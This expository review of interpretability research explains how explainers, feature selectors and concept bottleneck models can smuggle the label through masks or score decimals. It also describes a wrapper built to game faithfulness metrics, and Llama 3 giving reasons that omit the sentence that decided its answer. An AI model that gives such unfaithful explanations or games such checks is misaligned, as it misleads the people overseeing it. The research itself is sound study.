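# Faithfulness of interpretability methods that route predictions through auxiliary latent variables

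## What it means to explain a network through latent variables

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain trained models in terms people can understand. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Anyone with the model file can read the weights, but reading them does not reveal why the network labelled one photograph a goldfinch and another a warbler.

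A common way to explain a network is to train a second model with a human-readable part and treat that part as an explanation of the first. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) classify such auxiliary models as *post-hoc* explanations, which researchers produce after training has finished. *Intrinsic* explanations come from a model whose architecture also serves as its explanation. The paper warns that a false but convincing explanation creates unsupported confidence in a model.

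The *target network* is the trained network whose behaviour needs explaining. As it processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its *activations*. The *explainer* is the model or part added to produce the explanation. It contains at least one *auxiliary latent variable*, an intermediate quantity that the explainer introduces and through which its own prediction passes.

Suppose a target network classifies bird species from photographs. An explainer might compute a score for "has a yellow belly" and another for "has a black crown", then predict the species from those scores. If it gives a goldfinch a high yellow-belly score and labels it correctly, that doesn't show that the target network relied on belly colour. The explainer may have learned from its own training data that birds with yellow bellies are often goldfinches, while the target network relied on the thistles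 in the background. The *auxiliary pathway*, the route from input to prediction through the explainer's own learned parts, would then have solved the task by itself, and the correct label would be no evidence about the target network.

### Three ways to wire an explainer

How much room the auxiliary pathway has depends on where the latent variables get their values and what turns them into a prediction.

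In one arrangement, the explainer computes its latents from the target network's activations and passes them back through that network's own output layers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, split a network at an intermediate layer. They score each concept by how closely the activations there align with the concept's direction, and a learned mapping converts the scores back into a vector of the shape the upper half takes as input. The upper half then finishes the computation with its original weights, so only the connection between the halves is new. Yeh and colleagues chose this over training a new upper half partly because it makes their measure depend on the architecture and parameters of the model being explained. It also takes less compute to train.

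The mapping is still learned, though. In their experiments, it is a small two-layer network with 500 hidden units. Their completeness score measures how sufficient a set of concepts is by how often the rebuilt prediction matches the *true label*, relative to the original network's accuracy. A mapping that corrected some of the target network's mistakes would therefore raise the score.

A second arrangement reads the latents from the activations but sends them to a newly trained output layer. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study explainers of this type in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A frozen network supplies activations, a learned projection turns them into concept scores, and a new classifier predicts the class from the scores. This keeps the target network's lower layers but replaces the layer that turned activations into the original decision,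 so the explanation describes a decision rule that the target network never used. Schmalwasser and colleagues also show that meaningless random projections can reach competitive accuracy, so good accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

The explainer can also be a separate model that computes its latents from the raw input. In a causal proxy model (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*), a second language model reads the same text as the target network and learns to reproduce its outputs. The target network is not used at prediction time and influences the explainer only through the outputs that served as training examples. If the explainer were trained on true labels instead, the target network would have no influence on it, and it would just be another classifier for the same task.

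Keeping more of the target network in the path limits the auxiliary pathway but does not eliminate it. Any of the three arrangements can also have a *side channel*, a route by which information reaches the prediction without passing through the readable variables.

### Task accuracy, agreement and faithfulness

*Task accuracy* is how often a prediction matches the correct label. *Agreement* is how often the explainer's output matches the target network's output, including where the target network is wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics for explainable AI, lists this comparison under fidelity as a common test of such stand-in models. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes how the target network itself produces its output. Researchers often use task accuracy and agreement in its place because, unlike faithfulness, both can be counted directly.

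An explainer's accuracy can differ substantially from its agreement with the network it explains. In an invented example, a bird classifier labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Its explainer labels 900 correctly, but gives the same answer as the classifier on 790 and reproduces only 40 of the classifier's 200 errors.

| Invented example: 1,000 photographs | Network right (800) | Network wrong (200) |
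|---|---|---|
| Explainer right | 750 | 150 |
| Explainer wrong, same answer as the network | 0 | 40 |
| Explainer wrong, different answer | 50 | 10 |

The explainer has a task accuracy of 90% and agrees with the network on 79% of photographs, but on only 20% of those the network got wrong. On 150 photographs, the network named the wrong bird and the explainer named the right one, so the explainer was not copying the process that produced the network's answers on those photographs.

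The 79% looks high mostly because both models are usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the formula for how often two classifiers will both be right or both be wrong if their errors are unrelated. It is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. For accuracies of 80% and 90%, that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. In the invented example, both models are right on 750 photographs and both are wrong on 50, so they match on 80%, only six points more than unrelated errors would give.

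*Beyond accuracy* (2020) makes this correction with a measure called *error consistency*, which divides the excess over chance by the excess that perfect agreement would give. Here that is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure cannot be high for two classifiers of substantially different accuracy. An explainer that makes only 100 errors cannot reproduce all 200 of the network's, so 0.23 should be compared with a maximum of about 0.62 rather than 1. Shared errors can also make two classifiers look more alike than they are, since unrelated classifiers may both fail on the same blurred photograph.

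An explainer can also match a network's outputs closely without capturing the task well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, distinguishes matching a network from matching the task signal, the regularity in the data that makes prediction possible. Eshbaugh fits a linear model to the outputs of a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs, and scores each fit by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for (1 is perfect). The linear copy scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the real costs, which was worse than the 0.78 scored by a linear model trained directly on those costs. The network scored 0.87 on the real costs. Its errors presumably explain part of the gap between the two linear models. If its outputs had equalled the true average cost for every kind of customer, the two linear fits would have been the same, apart from sampling noise.

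Eshbaugh's second case uses California house prices, with training restricted to the middle 80% of the income range. The linear copy predicted prices worse than the network inside that range but better among the richest 10%, where the network's error rose from 0.519 to 0.927. The copy's fit to the network was about 0.65 in both groups, so agreement did not reflect the change. Both cases are small regression problems with linear copies, so they say little about how often the gap arises elsewhere. They do show that agreement measures closeness to the network, while task accuracy measures closeness to the true values. An explainer with a strong auxiliary pathway risks the reverse problem, capturing the task signal but not the network.

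### Why agreement is still not faithfulness

Suppose the explainer matched the bird classifier on all 1,000 photographs, errors included. Inferring from this agreement that its yellow-belly score is a faithful explanation would rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the Model Assumption. This is the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report that the literature relies on it and leave its merits for others to discuss.

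There is some evidence that models can give similar answers but differ in what those answers depend on. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models in pairs on yes-or-no questions about a passage. They recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, and found a median squared correlation of 0.718 between models. They then deleted sentences from the prompt one at a time and recorded how far each deletion moved the answer. The median squared correlation for these effects was 0.451.

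But the result supports only a narrower claim, that high pooled agreement is a poor guide to whether two models depend on the same parts of the input. For questions whose correct answer was "true", the two medians were 0.498 and 0.428, and for "false" ones they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models got right, the order reversed. Much of the original 0.718 was agreement about which answer was correct, the same inflation as in the invented example. The models also had not been trained to imitate one another, as an explainer might be.

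Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with a different confusion, between faithfulness and *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, but the highlights would still be false about which words mattered.

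Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings of explanations and human-provided correct answers as tests of faithfulness. A rater who could tell whether "yellow belly" was the network's reason for classifying a bird would already understand the network. Checking the explanation against a field guide only tests whether the description fits the bird. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any readable explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere. Researchers have not yet agreed on a scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers assess through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

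### Interventions on a two-variable network

Outputs on ordinary inputs don't settle whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers change something inside the network and observe the effect. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally have set it, and lets the rest of the system run. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened under such a change, for example that the network would have output another species if the animal's belly had been white. Counterfactuals are hard to observe in the outside world. Wu and colleagues note that nobody ever sees the same text written under the same circumstances with one concept altered. But inside a network, researchers can overwrite a state and run the computation again.

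That leaves the choice of what to write in. An *interchange intervention* takes the value that the same state has on a second input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and two internal units:

- *u* = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q*
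- *v* = 0.05*p* + 0.50*q*

The output is "true" when *u* + *v* exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network computes "*p* and *q*" without error. The proposed explanation is that *u* stands for *p*, *v* stands for *q*, and the output is true when both *p* and *q* are true. One interchange intervention tests this explanation as follows.

1. Run the *base* input, *p* false and *q* true. This gives *u* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.50.
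2. Run the *source* input, *p* true and *q* false, and note that *u* = 0.45.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite *u* with 0.45.
4. Read the output. The sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, which falls short of 1, so the output is "false".
5. Work out what the explanation predicts. If *u* stands for *p*, the swap has made *p* true, *q* was true already, and the output should be "true".

The explanation fails this test. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, there are 32 possible swaps, and the network departs from the explanation on 6 of them. It matches on the other 26, or 81.25%, which Geiger and colleagues report as the *interchange intervention accuracy*, though this score also has flaws.

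This happens because the weights give each unit a trace of the other input, and the sum passes 1 only when both traces are present. It is a small case of *leakage*, information in a variable beyond what its stated meaning covers. The pair *u* = 0.45, *v* = 0.50 occurs on no real input. That is some reason to discount the test if the explanation is only meant to predict the network's output, but less if it is meant to describe what *u* represents.

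Interchange interventions can also be used in training. *Causally supervised* training penalises wrong outputs on ordinary inputs, as usual, but it also intervenes on the model being trained and penalises it when the resulting output differs from a reference. In Geiger and colleagues' method, the reference is the proposed causal model. One such update to the toy network raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and adjusts the output stage slightly, after which all 32 swaps produce the predicted outputs. In one version of Wu and colleagues' method, the swapped states belong to the proxy, and the reference is the target network's output on an edited text.

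The toy network gives identical outputs on every possible input before and after the update. Yet the explanation "*u* stands for *p*" passes every swap on one version and fails some on the other, so the Model Assumption is false even when two networks agree on every input. The update changed the network it was applied to. Causal supervision of an explainer likewise gives the *explainer* tidy latent variables, and whether the target network has similar ones still has to be tested on the target network.

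An explainer trained only on outputs would receive the same training data from both versions of the toy network, so it could not distinguish them. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) state that explanations should depend on the model being explained, a requirement they call model relativism. This explainer would not meet it. A *target swap* checks for that dependence by replacing the target network. An *input-only baseline*, a comparable model with no access to the network's activations, shows how much of the explainer's success depends on the network.

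## Learned feature selectors that pass the answer through the mask

A short list of input features, such as a few pixels of a photograph or a few words of a review, is one of the simplest explanations of a prediction, but finding the right features can be slow. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, note that two popular methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, run the target network thousands of times for each explanation. Their own method, L2X, trains a second network to pick the features, and each explanation then needs only one pass through that network. Researchers call such methods *amortized* because they spread the computation of one training run over all later explanations.

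### Training a selector and a predictor together

L2X has two parts. The *selector* takes the whole input and outputs a *mask*, which marks the features that stay visible. This mask is the auxiliary latent variable. The *predictor* receives the input with the hidden features set to zero and outputs a probability for each class. In L2X, the user fixes the number of visible features, while *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets that number vary from one input to the next.

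Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write both methods as one objective. Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to maximise the average of

log *p*(*y* | *m*(*x*, *s*)) − λ*R*(*s*)

where

- *x* is the input and *y* is the label;
- *s* is the mask that the selector produces from *x*, and *m*(*x*, *s*) is the masked input;
- *p* is the probability that the predictor gives to *y*;
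- *R*(*s*) grows with the number of visible features, and λ sets the price of each one. L2X uses its fixed limit instead of this penalty.

The label can come from the data or from a target network. Chen and colleagues use a target network's output probabilities, so L2X is trained to agree with that network rather than to be accurate on the task.

The rationale for the objective is that if the predictor can recover *y* from a few features, those features must be informative. But the predictor receives both the values of the visible features and their positions, which the selector chose after processing the entire input.

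### A two-pixel example

Suppose a set of images contains two classes, A and B. The top left and top right pixels are each black or white at random, regardless of class, but the rest of the image shows the class clearly. The selector reveals only the top left pixel when the image belongs to class A and only the top right pixel when it belongs to class B. The predictor outputs A whenever the top left pixel is visible and B whenever the top right pixel is visible.

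Accuracy is 100%, even though the colours of the two pixels carry no information about the class, so anyone who knew only that pixel 1 was white would have to guess. The selector classifies the input itself and passes the answer to the predictor through the mask.

Training rewards the selector for passing the answer through the mask. When one revealed pixel identifies the class, the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so with a penalty of λ per pixel the score is −λ. If the selector instead revealed pixels of the pictured object, and the predictor needed three of them to reach the same certainty, the score would be −3λ. Revealing pixel 1 for class A and nothing for class B would raise the average score to −λ/2 when the classes are equally common.

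A selector trained with a target network's outputs as labels can still pass the answer through the mask, because it can learn to predict those outputs, including the errors. Concept scores and written explanations can also encode the answer. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network trained to output the coefficients of a simple linear model for each input could hide the answer in the coefficients.

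### The early demonstration

Jethani and colleagues prove that the two-pixel failure is general. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with every extra feature revealed, then the best solution to the joint objective never reveals more than one feature. In their proof, the selector needs *K* different masks to pass on one of *K* classes. With *D* features, *D* masks reveal exactly one feature, which is enough when *K* is no larger than *D*. Revealing more features can't improve the prediction and increases the penalty.

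They extend the argument to labels that the input does not fully determine. The predictor can treat each mask as an index into a stored list of class probabilities, so the selector can also pass on its uncertainty. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 307,721 masks with at most two visible pixels, enough to encode very fine differences in probability.

These proofs describe the best solution, which training may not reach. In experiments on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, L2X classified digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

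To test whether the selected pixels were informative, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on randomly masked inputs. Each feature stays visible with probability one half, regardless of the image, so during training the mask carries no information about the class and EVAL-X can learn only from the visible values. They then gave EVAL-X the features the selector picked and measured its accuracy.

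They also proposed a repaired selector, REAL-X. Its predictor trains only on random masks, as EVAL-X does, while the selector learns to pick features from which that predictor can recover the label. A control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation procedure but trains both parts jointly. For each method, the researchers used the setting that revealed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a network given the whole image.

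| MNIST | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits gives about 10% accuracy, so L2X's pixel was almost useless on its own. The other drops are harder to interpret. INVASE revealed much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation rather than to the selector encoding the answer in its mask. REAL-X lost seven points even though its predictor never trained on the selector's masks, presumably because the selector had adapted to flaws in that predictor.

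The second image task used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. Under EVAL-X, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%, both close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether each selection gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This is good evidence that REAL-X revealed medically useful regions, but not that it was faithful, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave about human ratings. The methods also learned from the recorded diagnoses, so there was no target network to be faithful to.

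A second, less obvious failure of joint training is that the selector can omit an input that determines which other inputs it selects. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for heart injury, troponin, determines which scan helps to predict death. A heart scan is informative if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if it is normal. A selector can reveal the right scan and omit troponin, because the choice of scan already indicates the troponin result. They call such an omitted input a *control flow* feature.

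They tested this on three synthetic datasets with eleven random features, where the eleventh determined which of the others set the label. The jointly trained methods selected the eleventh feature between 24% and 62% of the time, depending on the method and dataset. REAL-X always selected it, though on the first dataset about 11% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1% for INVASE. EVAL-X accuracy was a poor indicator of whether a method missed the eleventh feature. On the first dataset, L2X selected that feature only 24% of the time, yet its accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.4% under EVAL-X.

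### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both failures. An explanation consists of the positions *v* that the selector reveals and the values *a* at those positions. Let *E*ᵥ equal 1 when the selector reveals exactly *v*, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is *encoding* if, for some set of explanations that occurs with non-zero probability,

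*y* depends on *E*ᵥ, given that the features at *v* have the values *a*.

In the two-pixel example, half of the images in which pixel 1 is white belong to class A and half to class B. Among those for which the selector reveals pixel 1, all belong to class A. The selector's choice adds information about the class that the white pixel lacks, so the explanation encodes. A selector that always revealed pixel 1 would be useless but would not encode.

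Puli and colleagues use a small distribution to show how EVAL-X can still favour encoding. Three features *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* is 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time when *c* is 0. An encoding selector reveals *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never *c* itself. We can work out the scores of a perfectly trained EVAL-X by hand.

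| Features revealed | Encoding? | EVAL-X accuracy | Average log-probability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the feature it points to | No | 90% | −0.33 |
| Only the feature *c* points to | Yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always *a* | No | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | 50% | −0.69 |

The label matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* is 1 and 50% of the time when *c* is 0, so given *a* alone, EVAL-X assigns the matching label the average, 70%. But the encoding selector reveals *a* only when *c* is 1, so the matching label is correct 90% of the time. Accuracy therefore does not drop, and only the log-probability reflects EVAL-X's underconfidence.

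Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for an evaluation score. A *weak detector* gives its highest score only to non-encoding explanations. A *strong detector* ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. EVAL-X is a weak detector, since the non-encoding two-feature selection has the highest score in the table. It is not a strong detector, because the encoding selector scores higher than both non-encoding single-feature selections. This matters because users usually want short explanations, and a limit on length can rule out the highest-scoring non-encoding explanation.

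ROAR and FRESH fail even the weak standard. As Puli and colleagues describe them, both remove the selected features and give a high score if the label can't then be predicted from the rest. In the example, the encoding selector removes the only feature that matters once *c* is known, so it gets the top score. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) had already warned in *Don't be fooled* that retraining a model on altered inputs, as ROAR does, can reward methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed features.

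The proposed strong detector, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X log-probability and subtracts α times the mutual information between *y* and *E*ᵥ given the revealed values. This mutual information measures how much knowing the selector's choice reduces uncertainty about the label, and it is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. For the encoding selector in the table it is about 0.10, so with the experiments' weight of α = 20, the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. The theorem guarantees a large enough α for any given pair of explanations, but not a single value that works for all pairs. Both terms also have to be estimated with learned models.

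Puli and colleagues then used STRIPE-X to test REAL-X, the earlier fix. They built images in which a coloured patch determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture set the label, and let REAL-X reveal only one of the four patches. On every image, it revealed the relevant animal and omitted the colour. In a simulated task with the same structure, it made the equivalent selection on at least 80% of inputs. REAL-X had found the control flow feature in the 2021 experiments, where it could select extra features at a penalty, but under a hard limit of one feature it encoded information about the label in its choice of which feature to reveal.

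Language models that highlight their own reasons can also encode. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie. Each review ended with either a sentence that left the adjectives unchanged or an instruction to swap them. They prompted the model to give the movie's sentiment and list all the words behind its choice. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the movie but omitted the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the encoding threshold of −0.69. This was a single templated task, and the score covered only the five most common selections, so the result does not show how often encoding occurs in ordinary text.

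### Informative features and used features

A selector that passes all these tests reveals features that predict the label, but a particular network may not use them. In the goldfinch example, the target network relied on thistles, yet a yellow belly also predicts the species, so EVAL-X would score it highly.

Puli and colleagues distinguish explaining data from explaining a model, and recommend drawing the labels from the model's own predictions when explaining a model. This is an improvement, because the features must then predict the network's errors too. But the belly also predicts the output of a network that relies on thistles, as long as the two appear together. REAL-X and EVAL-X, like any method that learns only from a network's outputs, would fail a target swap between that network and one that relied on bellies but gave the same outputs.

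In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that an explanation can pass EVAL-X while using nothing from the network except its predicted label. They used a movie-review classifier with 92.5% accuracy. If it called a review positive, they highlighted the words in that review most typical of positive reviews in the training data, and if it called a review negative, they highlighted the words most typical of negative ones. With ten highlighted words, EVAL-X accuracy was 83.7%, within the 10% drop they allowed before counting a method as detected. With 100 words it was 92.4%. A single word gave only 61.5%, but researchers with access to EVAL-X could pick one word per review that made it output the desired label.

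An alternative is to run the target network itself on the masked input, but a review reduced to a tenth of its words is unlike the network's training data. Hsia and colleagues exploited this difference by wrapping a classifier in a second model that detected whether a text was intact, reduced to its highlights or stripped of them, and set the classifier's confidence accordingly. A common score called *comprehensiveness* measures how far confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. The wrapper raised that score from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights taken from the classifier's attention weights, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, without changing a prediction or a highlight on any intact test review. Ordinary classifiers have no such wrapper, so their scores may be less misleading. Still, a high score on masked text needs separate evidence that the network processes intact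 text in the same way.

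## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design with two parts. A *concept predictor* scores the input on properties people chose in advance, such as "has a yellow belly". A *label predictor* then computes the label from those scores alone. The scores can encode the label in their decimals, much as a mask can encode it in its positions.

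A concept bottleneck model supplies its own explanation, so the explanation doesn't have to match a separate target network. The predicted label depends only on the concept scores, so whether the explanation is faithful depends on whether each score contains only the information that its name suggests. Researchers also fit concept layers to already trained networks, which adds further problems.

### Training the model and correcting its concepts

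Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- *Independent* training teaches the label predictor from the true concept labels. It receives the concept predictor's scores only at test time.
- *Sequential* training finishes the concept predictor first, then teaches the label predictor from its scores.
- *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. As λ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary training without concepts.

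They tested these on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts and an arthritis grade as the label, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the CUB dataset, with 112 concepts.

| Training | X-ray grade error (root mean square) | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
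| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (concepts read out afterwards) |

The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, and on birds joint training closed most of the gap to the standard network. Better concept scores may explain part of that gain and extra information in the scores may explain the rest, but the error rates don't show how much each contributed.

For the bird concepts, Koh and colleagues replaced the attributes recorded for each photograph with the majority values for its species. A concept predictor could therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting that species' attributes.

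The design's main attraction is that a user can correct a concept by hand. If the model gives a high score to "bone spur" because of a flaw in the X-ray, a radiologist can set that score to "absent" and rerun the label predictor. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concept mistakes improved accuracy considerably. They note that a correction is only meaningful if the scores align with the true concepts, and propose concept accuracy as an estimate of that alignment. But concept accuracy can be perfect even when the scores also contain a lot of other information.

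### A worked example of leakage

Suppose that half the birds in a dataset belong to species A and half to species B, and that half of each species have yellow bellies. Belly colour then carries no information about the species. A jointly trained model could still produce these scores for "has a yellow belly":

| Belly | Species | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | A | 0.9 | 1 |
| Yellow | B | 0.8 | 1 |
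| Not yellow | A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Not yellow | B | 0.1 | 0 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that outputs A for 0.9 and 0.2, and B for 0.8 and 0.1, also has an accuracy of 100%. Rounding the scores brings label accuracy down to 50%. So would a user who looked at each bird and confirmed the model's answer, if confirming meant writing in a 1 or a 0. (The label predictor must be flexible enough to exploit the code. One that could only apply a single cut-off to the score would reach 75%.)

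Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores for this problem. In the form used by Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, *concept-task leakage* for concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

where *c*ᵢ is the true concept, *ĉ*ᵢ is the model's score for it, *y* is the label, *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable. In the example, the label has 1 bit of entropy, the score supplies all of it and the true concept supplies none, so CTL is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1.

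*Inter-concept leakage* measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ)] / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ) *H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)))

Leaking the label into several concepts also makes the concepts leak into one another. Suppose the model also scores "has a black crown", a concept unrelated to both the belly and the species, and encodes the species in that score's decimals too. Each score now takes four equally common values, so each has 2 bits of entropy. The scores share 1 bit because both encode the species, while the true concepts share none. ICL is therefore 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5.

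### Leakage without access to the label

Margeloiu and colleagues reported early signs of the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They found that a jointly trained model learns information about the label before the concept layer. They also used saliency maps to mark the pixels that most affect each concept prediction. Under both joint and independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. A concept predictor that recognised the species and recalled its attributes would produce maps like these, though the faithfulness of saliency maps also needs testing. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only independent training might offer interpretability, accuracy and useful corrections together.

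Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can leak label information even when the concept predictor is trained without the label. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept predictor for "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a label predictor trained afterwards on the two scores did this with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores varied with how far each image lay from the concept predictor's boundary for a four or a five, and that distance differed between digits.

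A second experiment tests a model that lacks a needed concept. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and defined the label as true when at least two were positive. They gave the model only two concepts, the signs of the first two numbers. When those signs differ, the label depends on the sign of the third number, so no model that predicts from the first two signs alone can exceed an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half.) The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

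Adding a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept did not stop the leakage. The unit did not consistently align with that concept, and sometimes contained information about the named concepts instead. Removing correlations between concept representations also failed, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

### Hard concepts and side channels

Mahinpei and colleagues traced these failures to *soft* concepts, whose scores can take any value in a range. *Hard* concepts take only the values 0 and 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared the two on datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the label. Label accuracy was high with soft concepts and close to 50% with hard ones, as in the worked example.

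A large set of hard (yes-or-no) concepts can still describe an input in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about handwritten digits than expected. High accuracy with hard concepts is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are relevant to the task.

Rounding also lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed two additions in 2022. The first is an *autoregressive* concept predictor, which predicts the concepts in sequence and bases each prediction on the earlier ones, so the relations between concepts no longer have to be encoded in the decimals that rounding removes. The second is a side channel from the input to the label, which supplies information missing from the concepts but, as Moreau and colleagues point out, makes the model less interpretable.

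Later tests of the autoregressive model show how much an ordinary concept bottleneck model can depend on leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) used MPI3D, a set of images generated from a few known factors. The label was an object's shape, and the concepts were the other factors except the object's horizontal and vertical position. These concepts predict shape only weakly. The last column below gives the share of uncertainty about horizontal position that a model's internal representation removed, beyond what the concepts provided.

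| Model on MPI3D | Label accuracy | Uncertainty removed about the omitted factor |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 100.0% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 28.1% |
| Autoregressive | 24.2% | 28.2% |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 92.7% | 10.7% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 24.9% | 0.0% |

Every concept model here predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. The ordinary model also predicted the label nearly perfectly, which the concepts could not account for, so it behaved much like the worked example. The autoregressive model's representation contained just as much extra information, but its label predictor could not use it because the restriction comes after the representation.

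### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck. Training requires each score to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information, so a score that encoded the entire image would satisfy the requirement.

Their *minimal* concept bottleneck model adds that penalty. Information theory calls this an *information bottleneck*, a constraint that keeps what is relevant to a chosen variable and discards the rest. The aim is to make *I*(*z*ⱼ; *x* | *c*ⱼ) zero, so that once the true concept *c*ⱼ is known, the score *z*ⱼ reveals nothing more about the input *x*. For a yes-or-no concept it works as follows:

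1. Fix a target score of 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent".
2. Penalise the squared distance between the model's score and the target.
3. Add random noise to the score before the label predictor receives it.

In the worked example, the penalty would push the two "yellow" scores towards the same value, and the noise would obscure any small remaining difference. The targets also make it clear which score to enter when correcting a concept. Ordinary models have no set score for "present", so researchers usually enter the 95th percentile of the observed scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

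The strong penalty removed all the measured leakage on MPI3D, and label accuracy fell to the level the concepts could support. The effect was smaller on ordinary photographs. On CUB, measured leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4% and species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small images of everyday objects and animals, measured leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

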